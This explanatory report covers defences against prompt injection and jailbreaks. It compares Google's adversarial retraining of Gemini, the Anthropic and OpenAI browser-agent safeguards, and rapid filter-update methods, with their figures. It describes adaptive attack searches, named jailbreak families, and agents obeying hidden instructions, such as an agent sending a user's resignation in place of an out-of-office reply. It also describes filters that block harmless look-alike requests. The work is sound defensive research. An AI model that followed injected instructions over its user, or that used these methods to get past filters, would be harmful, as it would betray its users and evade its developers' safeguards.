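Adapted attacks did worse than existing ones against two of the filters. Shi and colleagues suspect that a defence can deprive the search program of useful feedback without making the model any less vulnerable. A real attacker can use whichever text works, so the higher figure in each row is the better measure of risk. By that measure, only the warning and the user-instruction classifier gave strong protection.

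The user-instruction classifier does not take the attacker's text as input. If the user asked for a summary and Gemini tries to send an email, the mismatch is obvious. The classifier is weaker when the attacker's aim resembles the user's, such as when the user asks Gemini to forward some emails and the hidden text changes the recipient. The drawback of the warning is that users sometimes want an agent to share private information with someone they trust.

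Shi and colleagues measured false positives on the older Gemini 1.5, using 10,000 summaries of spam emails that contained no attack. The retrieved-data classifier wrongly flagged 82.1% of them with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 31.1% with the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. Self-reflection flagged none with Flash and 2% with Pro. The classifier was Google's ShieldGemma, fine-tuned to detect harmful content, and the researchers thought spam resembled what it had learned to flag. They had not fine-tuned any classifier to detect prompt injection, and expected this would be necessary for a low false-positive rate. They did not measure how often the user-instruction classifier blocked legitimate actions.

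The position of a defence in the prompt also mattered. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, a single example placed after the untrusted email reduced attack success from 98.4% to 19.8%, while examples in the system prompt never reduced it below 89%. But instructions placed after the email made ordinary email summaries worse.

Some defences stopped working when the main model changed. Spotlighting kept attack success at or below 3% in an email test on Gemini 1.5 Flash, but in a calendar test on Gemini 2.0, even attacks that had not been adapted to the defence succeeded up to 75% of the time. The tasks differed, but Shi and colleagues concluded that developers need to test defences again on each new model. This applies even to defences that leave the model's weights unchanged.

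The defences also differ in how much delay or extra text they add. A separate classifier can run while Gemini writes its answer, so users may notice little delay, but paraphrasing has to finish before Gemini can start. Spotlighting roughly doubles the length of the untrusted text, which typically adds 100 to 200 tokens.

### How Google retrained Gemini

For Gemini 2.5, Shi and colleagues used adversarial training, mostly with examples that programs had generated.

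1. They created a large set of realistic conversations involving different tools, topics and private details.
2. The three attack programs found texts that worked, and a fourth program used these to write many thousands of variations.
3. The researchers ran the successful attacks again with the warning in place and kept the responses in which the attack failed. They then used the user-instruction classifier to remove any response that still followed the hidden instructions.
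4. They fine-tuned the model to give the remaining safe responses. They also used reinforcement learning, which did not need prepared responses.

The two strongest defences that left the weights unchanged thus supplied the examples for retraining the model, and nobody had to write thousands of answers by hand. The model generated the answers itself, so they stayed close to its normal behaviour, and this reduced the risk that retraining would damage its other abilities.

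The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool, to test whether the protection would carry over from one to the other. All the attacks in this table were adapted to the model they targeted.

| Task | Attack program | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, included in training | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, included in training | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, included in training | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
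| Calendar, excluded from training | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, excluded from training | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, excluded from training | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The attacks' average success rate fell from 89% to 42%. Gemini 2.5 almost completely resisted attacks that used random-looking text, but the best attack in ordinary language still worked more than half the time on the email task and nearly every time on the calendar task.

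Retraining looked much more effective against existing attacks. Shi and colleagues collected 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, all involving tools that the training had excluded. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. The researchers write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had tested only these attacks. A developer could truthfully report that retraining had stopped four fifths of known attacks, even though an attacker who ran a new search could still succeed 94.6% of the time.

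The lower figure may be closer to what most users faced at first. @IT's *Googleが20億のWebを分析 AIを狙う「間接的プロンプトインジェクション」の実態* (2026) describes how Google's threat intelligence team scanned a public archive of web pages. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but most looked like pranks or experiments. The team found no significant number of attacks that used the advanced techniques researchers had published in 2025. It expected attackers to become more sophisticated as agents became more useful targets.

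Google did not publish results for a version of Gemini 2.5 without the adversarial training, so the figures do not isolate the training's effect. Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model, and Shi and colleagues had found that models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack. They think the greater capability probably hid some of the training's benefit against attacks in ordinary language.

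Google included the adversarial data in Gemini's regular training, and Shi and colleagues found no noticeable loss of general ability. An early version of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392 on LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes, which put it level with other top models. But a leaderboard based on ordinary conversations would probably not reveal an agent that had become too suspicious, for example one that ignored instructions in a document the user had told it to follow. Shi and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate for Gemini 2.5, how long the retraining took or what it cost.

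### Retraining and filters compared

The calendar task allows a rough comparison, since Shi and colleagues tried several fixes on it against adapted TAP attacks.

| Model and defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0, no defence | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5, retrained | 94.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 with the warning | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5, retrained, with the warning | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 with the user-instruction classifier | 3.0% |

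A classifier not trained for this task worked far better than retraining. The comparison puts retraining at a disadvantage, because Google had left the calendar tool out of the training data. It may also overstate how well the warning and the classifier work. The attacker in this test needed Gemini to issue only one extra command, and Shi and colleagues warn that both defences may struggle with attacks that involve several steps. Retraining still helped, since the warning worked better on the retrained model than on the old one.

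Anthropic published a more direct comparison in November 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.5. It tested four models in its browser extension without safeguards, with its original safeguards, and with improved ones. An automated attacker combined techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment.

| Attack success rate | Model alone | Old safeguards | New safeguards |
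|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Anthropic trains its models with reinforcement learning to resist prompt injections in simulated web pages. Without the new safeguards, Opus 4.5 resisted injections better than the other models, but Sonnet 4.5 was no more resistant than Sonnet 4. The safeguards helped every model, and the oldest model with them was safer than the newest without them. Anthropic had improved both the classifiers that look for injections and how the system guides the model after a detection, so the gain did not come from detection alone. These are the company's own figures, and it did not report how often the new safeguards interfered with harmless pages.

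Google has added a safeguard to its Chrome browser that is similar to its strongest classifier. Génération-NT's *Comment Chrome va-t-il sécuriser la navigation par IA ?* describes the User Alignment Critic, a separate model based on Gemini that checks each action the agent proposes against the user's original goal and can veto the action. The model receives a description of the action but not the web page, so the page's author cannot influence it directly.

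### The update loop for ChatGPT Atlas

In October 2025, OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. In agent mode, ChatGPT looks at pages, clicks and types as the user would, including on sites where the user is logged in. Within days of the release, people were sharing prompt injections that worked on Atlas, according to Fortune (2025). At launch, OpenAI had systems for detecting and blocking attack campaigns, and offered a mode in which the agent works without being logged in to the user's accounts.

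OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 22, 2025) explains how the company looks for further weaknesses and fixes them.

1. An automated attacker, itself a language model trained by reinforcement learning, writes an injection and tries it on a simulated copy of the agent. It receives a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, revises the injection, and tries again.
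2. When it discovers a new type of successful attack, OpenAI trains the agent's model to ignore the hidden instructions and continue with the user's task. The training concentrates on attacks that currently work.
3. OpenAI releases the retrained model. By the time of the announcement, one such model had reached every Atlas user.
4. OpenAI also uses the records of the attacks to improve its monitoring, the safety instructions it gives the model, and other safeguards around it.

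Unlike outsiders, the automated attacker has access to the agent's full reasoning, which gives it an advantage. It found attacks that unfold over tens or hundreds of steps, and some strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's tests with human attackers or in outside reports. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent followed a hidden instruction and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI can also run new techniques that it sees real attackers using through the same loop.

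OpenAI calls the loop "rapid" but does not say how long one round takes. Atlas had been available for two months when the company announced the update, but that does not show when the automated attacker found the weakness. OpenAI published no success rates from before or after the retraining, no costs, and no measure of how the new model performed on ordinary tasks. Since the company changed the model and its safeguards together, outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

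The same announcement says that prompt injection, much like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The Decoder, a technology news site, called the comparison with scams misleading. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported that some outside experts saw the risk as inherent in the technology. Google's Chrome team agrees that developers cannot guarantee safety inside the model. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* quotes the team's explanation that a language model processes instructions and data as one sequence of text and behaves probabilistically.

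According to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*, the security firm Zenity told OpenAI the month after OpenAI's announcement that it had got past Atlas's protections, though it found Atlas the best protected of the browser agents it tested. OpenAI replied that it had strengthened Atlas with further updates during 2026.

### Later results for agents

In March 2026, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI described a more general kind of retraining in *IH-Challenge*. They trained GPT-5-Mini to prioritize the most trusted source when instructions conflict. The system prompt ranks highest, followed by the developer that built the application, the user, and text from tools. As in the Atlas loop, they generated new attacks during training.

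Across 16 tests, some of them unlike the training data, the model's average robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. In general safety tests, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7% and the model became more helpful. It lost little general ability. It also reached the maximum score on OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection against agents, but that test uses a fixed set of attacks, and Shi and colleagues showed that such tests can mislead.

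OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT favours retraining over filters that scan incoming text. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), most of the attacks the company knows of fail because safety training makes the agent refuse. The filters usually miss well-developed attacks, because these read like plausible business messages and the filters lack the context to recognise the deception. Outside researchers reported one such attack from 2025, which worked 50% of the time in testing.

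OpenAI relies on a safeguard called Safe Url for attacks that get past the training. It detects when the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, and either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. Google also combines training with other safeguards. Its *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* lists classifiers for incoming text, checks by the model, and fixed rules about which links an agent may open, because "no detector catches every injection attempt".

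Users can also give up some functions for safety. *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI introduced in June, turns off live browsing, agent mode and deep research. Turning these off needs no retraining, but the user loses much of what makes an agent useful.

Developers have made uneven progress in making the models themselves resist prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results that Anthropic published in July for several companies' models on a test by the security firm Gray Swan.

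| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

OpenAI's newer model was almost as vulnerable as the one before it, seven months after the company described its loop for Atlas. These results do not measure how well Atlas resists attack, since OpenAI trains a separate version of its model for the browser and adds other safeguards. The success rate also depends heavily on the number of attempts, and attackers limited to one attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, a tenth of the rate for 15 attempts.

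Anthropic has reported much lower attack success rates for its browser agents over time, though the tests differed and the figures do not form a single trend. In August 2025, it reported that attacks on its browser extension succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards. For Opus 4.8 with the 2026 safeguards, it gives a rate below 0.08% against known techniques. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 test scenarios. Anthropic has said that human researchers consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems do, so a perfect score on an internal test does not rule out a successful attack by a skilled person.

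### What carries over to jailbreaks

Jailbreak fixes also need to be tested with attacks adapted to them, as the reworded prompts that got past GPT-3.5 in 2023 had already shown. A larger training set does not remove this need. Google trained on a far larger and more varied set of attacks than the 2024 fine-tuning experiments did, and a new search still found attacks that worked.

Developers can also use an automated attacker to defend against jailbreaks, as OpenAI did with its paired chatbots in early 2023. Teaching a model which instructions to trust should help against jailbreaks that tell it to disregard its developer's rules, but less against those that contain no conflicting instructions. For example, a harmful question reworded in the past tense doesn't tell the model to break any rules, so the model has to recognise the harm in the question itself.

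Google's encouraging result on general ability is less likely to carry over to jailbreaks. When a model detects a prompt injection, it can ignore the hidden text and still finish the user's task. The safe response to a jailbreak is often a refusal, so training a model to resist jailbreaks risks making it refuse harmless requests that look similar. Guo and colleagues found evidence that careful training can limit this problem, but they tested a small model and averaged their results over many types of conflict.

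The best filters against prompt injection would be almost useless against jailbreaks. The user-instruction classifier flags actions that the user did not request, but a jailbreaker has requested the forbidden answer. Asking the user for confirmation would also fail, because the jailbreaker would agree. A filter against jailbreaks has to judge the content of the request or the answer, which is harder than noticing that an agent is about to send an email when the user asked for a summary.

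Jailbreakers also have more room to experiment. Someone who plants a prompt injection usually has to write it in advance, for a conversation they cannot see, and needs the agent to carry out a specific action. A jailbreaker sees every reply, can rephrase the request immediately, and may be satisfied with any of many useful answers. But the jailbreaker has to use the developer's own service, where monitoring can detect the attempts and the developer can close the account, whereas someone who plants an injection in a web page may not have an account.

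## Updating a filter from a few observed attacks

A developer that monitors its own service may notice a new jailbreak when only one or two people have used it, but the retraining experiments of 2024 and 2025 used hundreds or thousands of attacks. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a developer could update a filter from a single example.

The team came from Anthropic, New York University and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They were pessimistic about existing defences, some of which outsiders had publicly broken within hours of their release. Research on similar attacks against image-recognition systems had made little progress in ten years. Peng and colleagues therefore proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each one quickly, instead of aiming for a defence that nobody can break.

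### Turning one example into a thousand

The researchers put the same input filter, Meta's Llama Guard 2, in front of GPT-4o, the small Llama 3 and Mistral 7B. They used six families of jailbreak: PAIR, ReNeLLM, Skeleton Key, many-shot jailbreaking, Crescendo and Cipher. For each family they also prepared an altered version, which the study calls an out-of-distribution variant, and kept it out of the training data to imitate an attacker who modifies a known technique.

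Their best method updated the filter in four steps.

1. They gave another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, one successful attack from each family.
2. That model summarised how the attack worked and wrote 1,000 similar prompts per family, aimed at other harmful requests.
3. The researchers mixed these prompts with an equal number of harmless requests from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on the mixture.
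4. They adjusted the filter's threshold so that the system refused as many of the harmless training requests as before.

Most of the benefit came from the generated variants. When the researchers trained the filter on copies of the single example, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% when they used 1,000 variants per family. The quality of the model that wrote the variants mattered less. Replacing the weakest model with the strongest reduced the remaining successes by about 40%, and some stronger models did worse than weaker ones. The method worked even though some of the generated prompts were useless because they did not reproduce the original technique.

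Generating variants also helps with retraining. Google did this for Gemini 2.5, and a developer could add the same 1,000 prompts to the main model's training data. The filter was trained on 10,000 to 12,000 texts, half of them attacks, in a single pass. Peng and colleagues do not report how many hours this took or what it cost.

### Five methods compared

The team tried five ways of using the same examples. None of them changed the main model's weights.

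| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filter fine-tuning | Trains Llama Guard 2 on the variants and harmless requests | Largest reduction on both original and altered attacks |
| Text patterns | A language model writes search patterns that match the attacks | Strong on original attacks, much less so on altered ones |
| Embeddings | Converts each prompt into a list of numbers and trains a simple classifier on the lists | Also lost much of its effect on altered attacks |
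| Examples for the filter | Shows Llama Guard 2 the five known attacks most similar to each new prompt | Less effective than fine-tuning, but held up better than text patterns on altered attacks |
| Added reminder | Adds a sentence to the user's prompt before the main model reads it | Sometimes did better on altered attacks than on original ones |

Search patterns match only the wording their author anticipated, so an attacker can often avoid them by changing the text. Fine-tuning apparently taught the filter something more general about each technique.

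If a filter is shown examples from a library of attacks, a developer can update it without any training by adding new attacks to the library. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes such a system, in which a program searches for newly published jailbreaks and refreshes the library every week or month. Filters trained from written rules, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, do not need anyone to observe an attack first.

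Fine-tuning the filter on one example from each family reduced the success rate of the original attacks by 99.6% and that of the altered versions by 93.6%. Refusals of harmless WildChat requests rose only slightly, partly because the researchers had set the threshold to keep refusals constant. They also suspected that Llama Guard 2's earlier training had not included WildChat, so the fine-tuning may have improved its handling of that dataset.

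WildChat's creators had filtered out inappropriate content, so these were mostly easy cases. The study did not measure how the updated filter treated harmless requests that resemble attacks, where retraining tends to do the most damage. A writer asking for help with a villain's dialogue is more likely to notice the update than someone asking for a recipe.

### The chance of success over many attempts

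The 99.6% reduction leaves the attacker with 0.4% of the original success rate, while the 93.6% reduction leaves 6.4%, which is 16 times as much. If an attack worked 50% of the time before the update, the original version would work 0.2% of the time afterwards and the altered version 3.2%.

Attackers can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

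$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

| Attempts | Before the update (50%) | Original attack (0.2%) | Altered attack (3.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 2% | 28% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 18% | 96% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 86% | almost 100% |

An attacker who modifies the technique and tries 100 times will almost certainly succeed. The attacker needs 22 attempts with the modified version to have a better than even chance of success, and 347 with the original.

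The formula assumes that the result of one attempt does not affect the chance that the next succeeds. But a filter normally gives the same prompt the same score each time, so an attacker gains little by resending a blocked prompt. If each attacker's prompt either always works or never works, the chance of success after 100 attempts would still be 3.2%. However, attackers can learn from their failures and improve the prompt, which would make the true chance higher than the formula gives. Once one person succeeds, others can copy the prompt.

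Repeated attempts are also easier for a developer to notice. At a success rate of 3.2%, an attacker fails about 30 times on average before the first success. A developer that reviews accounts with many blocked requests may be able to close the attacker's account before an attempt succeeds.

### Two limits of the experiment

Peng and colleagues did not retrain the three main models, so their study does not compare a filter update with retraining. Retraining GPT-4o on the same 1,000 variants might also have made it resist the attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had successfully retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo with fewer examples, but they used a different attack and test, so the two studies' results cannot show which method works better.

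The study also assumes that the developer notices successful attacks. The researchers had a large Llama 3 model judge which attacks produced harmful answers. A real service may have to rely on slow or expensive reviews, including by people, and it cannot respond to a jailbreak that nobody notices. Peng and colleagues suggest paying outsiders to report jailbreaks. They also note that people may test a new jailbreak on something mild, such as making the model repeat a swear word, before anyone uses it for something dangerous.

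Even quick detection comes after the first harmful answer. This may be acceptable if an attacker needs a long series of answers to do damage, since the developer can step in partway. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response alone may be inadequate if one answer is enough to cause serious harm.

The altered attacks were also fairly weak tests, because the researchers chose them in advance and did not search for prompts that would get past the updated filter. Google's tests on Gemini had shown how much difference such a search can make, and Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know about the method may find ways to exploit it. Attackers can also target the filter itself. The usual form of many-shot jailbreaking never got past Llama Guard 2, so the researchers changed it to mislead the filter as well as the main model. They could do this because Llama Guard 2 is a language model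 too and tends to follow instructions in the text it is checking.

### Retraining a filter every week

Peng and colleagues updated their filter once, but a developer has to keep updating a filter as users invent new jailbreaks. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied how quickly a filter goes out of date and whether developers can keep it current without people labelling new examples.

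The team, mostly from the University of California, Berkeley, collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from an archived website where users voted for the prompts that worked best. The researchers did not know how often people had used each prompt, so they estimated its daily popularity from the votes. The other 900 jailbreaks came from the collection that Shen and colleagues had used, which the researchers relabelled by hand. They kept only universal jailbreaks. The harmless requests came from WildChat.

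First they fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model, with 3 billion weights, on one month of labelled data and left it unchanged. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Then they retrained it every week in two different ways. In one version, the filter learned from the correct labels for all the new requests. In the other, called self-training, it labelled the new requests itself and learned from those labels.

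| Filter | Jailbreaks caught at 1% false positives | Jailbreaks caught at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly with correct labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly with its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Self-training worked as well as having people label everything. Piet and colleagues think this was because jailbreaks changed slowly in 2023. Each week's new prompts resembled earlier ones closely enough for the filter to label them correctly, and training on those labels prepared it for the next small change. In the last month of the data, a filter retrained monthly did as well as one retrained weekly.

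The method needs enough labelled data at the start. With only one week of it, the self-trained filter could not reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At a rate of 0.3%, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks when retrained weekly and 95.6% when retrained monthly, while a filter that was never retrained caught 95.5%. The researchers also tried to save money on training by keeping only the half of the data that the filter was least sure about, but the resulting filter did slightly worse than one trained once on the first month of data.

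Piet and colleagues use a separate filter because, they say, retraining a leading model is expensive and slow, so its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. They did not measure the cost or speed of retraining such a model, but their claim is consistent with the eight months between the GPT-3.5 versions that Shen and colleagues tested.

### Finding attacks that look new

Self-training fails when an attack does not resemble anything in the training data. Piet and colleagues tested the filter on two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak it had not been trained on. Of the prompts that produced harmful answers, the filter caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other.

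A second system, active monitoring, looks for such attacks after the model has answered. When an answer appears harmful, the system separates the part of the prompt that seems to be the jailbreak from the harmful request. It then tries that jailbreak on ten other harmful requests. If the answers include at least five different kinds of harm, the system reports a universal jailbreak.

Active monitoring caught 51% and 79% of the two unseen kinds. On the 2023 jailbreaks, it caught 95.9% of those that produced harmful answers, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate is too high for automatic blocking, but the system could give human analysts a short list of suspicious prompts. This partly solves a problem that Peng and colleagues had left open, which is how a developer learns that an attack has succeeded. An analyst could confirm a new jailbreak from the list and add it to the filter's training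 data.

Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers neither know about the filter nor try to get around it. This assumption matters especially with self-training, because when an attack gets past the filter, the filter labels it as harmless, and the next week's filter would learn to let similar prompts through. The researchers did not see the filter get worse in this way in their data, but none of the people who wrote those prompts in 2023 were trying to mislead this filter.

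### What the rates mean for a million requests

A filter that detects 99.7% of attacks with a 0.1% false positive rate can still block about as many harmless requests as attacks. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are attacks. The filter blocks 997 of the attacks and 0.1% of the 999,000 harmless requests, or 999 of them.

If $p$ is the share of requests that are attacks, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

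$$\text{harmless share of blocked requests} = \frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + dp}$$

The result depends heavily on $p$, which developers rarely publish. As a rough guide, Piet and colleagues found 54 jailbreaks among about 19,700 WildChat requests, or 2,740 per million. They may have missed some because they examined only prompts that had produced an apparently harmful answer. People who use a public research chatbot also may not behave like a company's customers.

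| Attacks per million requests | Caught | Missed | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless share of blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 100 | under 1 | 1,000 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 997 | 3 | 999 | 50% |
| 2,740 | 2,732 | 8 | 997 | 27% |

The filter blocks about the same number of harmless requests in every row, because nearly all requests are harmless in each case. The filter has a one in a thousand chance of blocking an ordinary user's request, however many attackers there are. The chance is much higher for users who often ask about sensitive subjects.

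A developer also has to decide where to set the filter's threshold. With 1,000 attacks per million requests, allowing 1% false positives instead of 0.1% would catch one more attack and block about 9,000 more harmless requests. Weekly retraining helps much more. At 0.1% false positives, it would reduce the number of missed attacks from 42, for a filter trained only once, to 3, without blocking any more harmless requests.

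### Attacks on models with filters attached

Most research on jailbreaks had tested the model without the filters used with it in real products. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran ten published attacks on seven models and checked the prompts and answers with six filters. An attack counted as successful only if the model gave a harmful answer and the filter blocked neither the prompt nor the answer.

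At least one filter could detect nearly every attack. The researchers conclude that earlier studies may have exaggerated the practical danger, because many attacks that succeed against a model alone produce text that a filter easily recognises. Filters made far less difference in Shen and colleagues' 2023 tests.

The finding is weaker than it sounds because one of the filters, Meta's PromptGuard, blocked every request, including the harmless ones. But OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose reasoning model used as a filter, also stopped most attacks and blocked far fewer harmless requests.

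To measure false positives, Xin and colleagues paired each of 417 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. The table shows how each filter handled these requests without any jailbreak.

| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless look-alikes blocked | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% | 0.46 seconds |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% | 0.03 seconds |
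| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.03 seconds |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 40.67 seconds |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 7.22 seconds |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 0.22 seconds |

(The paper gives the delays in seconds in a table and in milliseconds in the text. Seconds are more plausible, since a reasoning model cannot check a conversation in seven thousandths of a second.)

Even the better filters blocked 5% to 14% of the look-alikes, 50 to 140 times the 0.1% rate that Piet and colleagues measured on ordinary requests. One blocked request asked for a tutorial on how bomb technology had developed in recent decades. Most mistakes involved physical harm, followed by privacy and sexual content. People who study or work with such subjects would have their requests blocked far more often than once in a thousand.

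The threshold probably explains part of PromptGuard's poor result. When Piet and colleagues adjusted the threshold to allow 1% false positives, the filter caught 86.9% of their jailbreaks. The two teams used different requests, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, a developer should check a filter's threshold on its own users' requests before relying on the filter.

A small filter adds little delay, but a large one can be slow and expensive. Checking conversations with o3 cost just under one cent each, or $9,600 per million. In this test, LlamaGuard was slightly more accurate than o3 and added a fraction of the delay. Xin and colleagues recommend LlamaGuard and OpenAI's moderation service for routine use, and o3 where accuracy matters more than cost.

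Most of the attacks in this study were not designed to get past filters, and a limited budget kept the researchers from making many attempts. Their results show how existing filters handle existing attacks. An attacker who adapts to a particular filter would probably do better.

### An update loop on a live service

None of these experiments timed a filter update in a working product. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives such timings for a filter that the Chinese security company Sangfor sells to businesses. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, and the figures are the company's own.

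The filter is a small model with 1.7 billion weights. When it misses a new threat, the company updates it as follows.

1. Staff confirm the threat and collect at least 30 examples, which takes them about two hours.
2. Several large language models generate about 4,000 training examples in five hours. Half are harmful, and half are harmless requests, some of them deliberately close to the harmful ones.
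3. A program checks the examples for three hours. It keeps all those that the current filter gets wrong or is unsure about, and some of those it already handles well.
4. The company trains a new filter for six hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, using the new examples and those from earlier updates.
5. A program tests the result on the new threat and on earlier ones. If the filter falls slightly short, a further round of training adds about eight hours. If it falls far short, the process returns to the second step.

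An update therefore takes between 16 and 24 hours. Sangfor's staff previously needed 40 to 90 hours to label data, train the filter and correct its mistakes, and could deal with three or four new threats a month. Between April and June 2026, the new process dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the remaining one, an attack in a language that the generating models handled poorly, and staff took over.

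These times do not include finding the threat or the release review, both of which add to the delay that users experience. Ming and colleagues do not say how long the review takes or give a price, but six hours on eight chips is 48 chip-hours, a small amount of computing for a commercial AI product.

Of the six threats that the researchers describe in detail, three were jailbreaks that disguised a request in a new way, and three were kinds of harmful content that the filter had never learned to recognise. The researchers published detection and false-positive rates for two of the six, measured mostly on real customer requests.

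| Threat | Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play jailbreaks | March 2026 | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | After its update | 97.7% | 1.7% |
| Help with gambling | March 2026 | 42.6% | 17.8% |
| Help with gambling | After its update | 98.9% | 1.5% |

The old filter caught almost all the role-play jailbreaks, but only because it blocked two thirds of the harmless requests in the same style. The update barely changed the detection rate and removed nearly all of these false positives. A filter update can make a product less restrictive for ordinary users if the training data include enough harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks.

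After six updates, the filter still performed well on the first five threats, and its scores on six general safety tests stayed about the same or rose slightly. It also did well on three sets of jailbreaks that the researchers had recreated from published attacks and kept out of training. As in the other studies, nobody searched for new attacks against the updated filter.

Sangfor's process handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it would not catch a jailbreak spread over a long conversation. It also requires a person to confirm each new threat before training begins, unlike the self-training in Piet and colleagues' experiment. This slows the process, but Ming and colleagues kept the step because it makes it harder for an attacker to slip misleading examples into the filter's training data.

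## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 to 2026

Unlike Sangfor's updates, which start from observed attacks, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start from a list of written rules, which the company calls a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presented the first version in early 2025, and Anthropic replaced the design within a year.

The filters in these studies cover only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Almost all the published figures about them come from Anthropic.

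### From written rules to a trained filter

Sharma and colleagues built the first version as follows.

1. Staff write the constitution, which lists both forbidden and permitted content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes obtaining restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. The permitted list includes school chemistry, common medicines and the properties of household chemicals.
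2. A language model that Anthropic has trained to be helpful, but not to refuse, writes requests for every item on both lists and then answers them. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. A program multiplies these examples by translating them, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The team adds harmless texts collected from contractors.
4. The team fine-tunes an input filter and an output filter on the result. After every token of an answer, the output filter estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful.
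5. The team sets a threshold for each filter. It tries many pairs of thresholds and keeps the pair that catches the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed at most half a percentage point of extra refusals on longer WildChat conversations.
6. Paid attackers try to break the system, and the team uses what they find to improve the rules and the data.

The output filter can stop an answer mid-sentence, but it has to do so before the harmful part appears. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, the system cut the answer off too late about 1.2% of the time.

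Adding examples generated from the permitted list improved the filters' ability to catch attacks by over 40%. These examples help because a filter that cannot tell school chemistry from weapons chemistry gives both a high score. The developer then has to raise the threshold to avoid blocking students, which lets more attacks through.

When attackers find a gap, staff can add a missing subject to the forbidden list, or add a new disguise to those the program applies in step 3. When the filter blocks something harmless, they can add it to the permitted list. Either way, they then generate new examples and retrain the filter, without changing the main model's weights. Anthropic did this in August 2026, when it rewrote the biology rules for Claude Fable 5. Sharma and colleagues say they adapted their filters quickly during development, without collecting data by hand, but they don't say how long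 it took.

In early experiments, Anthropic's researchers retrained the main model on successful attacks, but the protection did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to computer code, so they turned to filters. They published no figures for these experiments, which makes them weaker evidence than the experiments on long prompts and reworded requests.

### Two months of paid attacks

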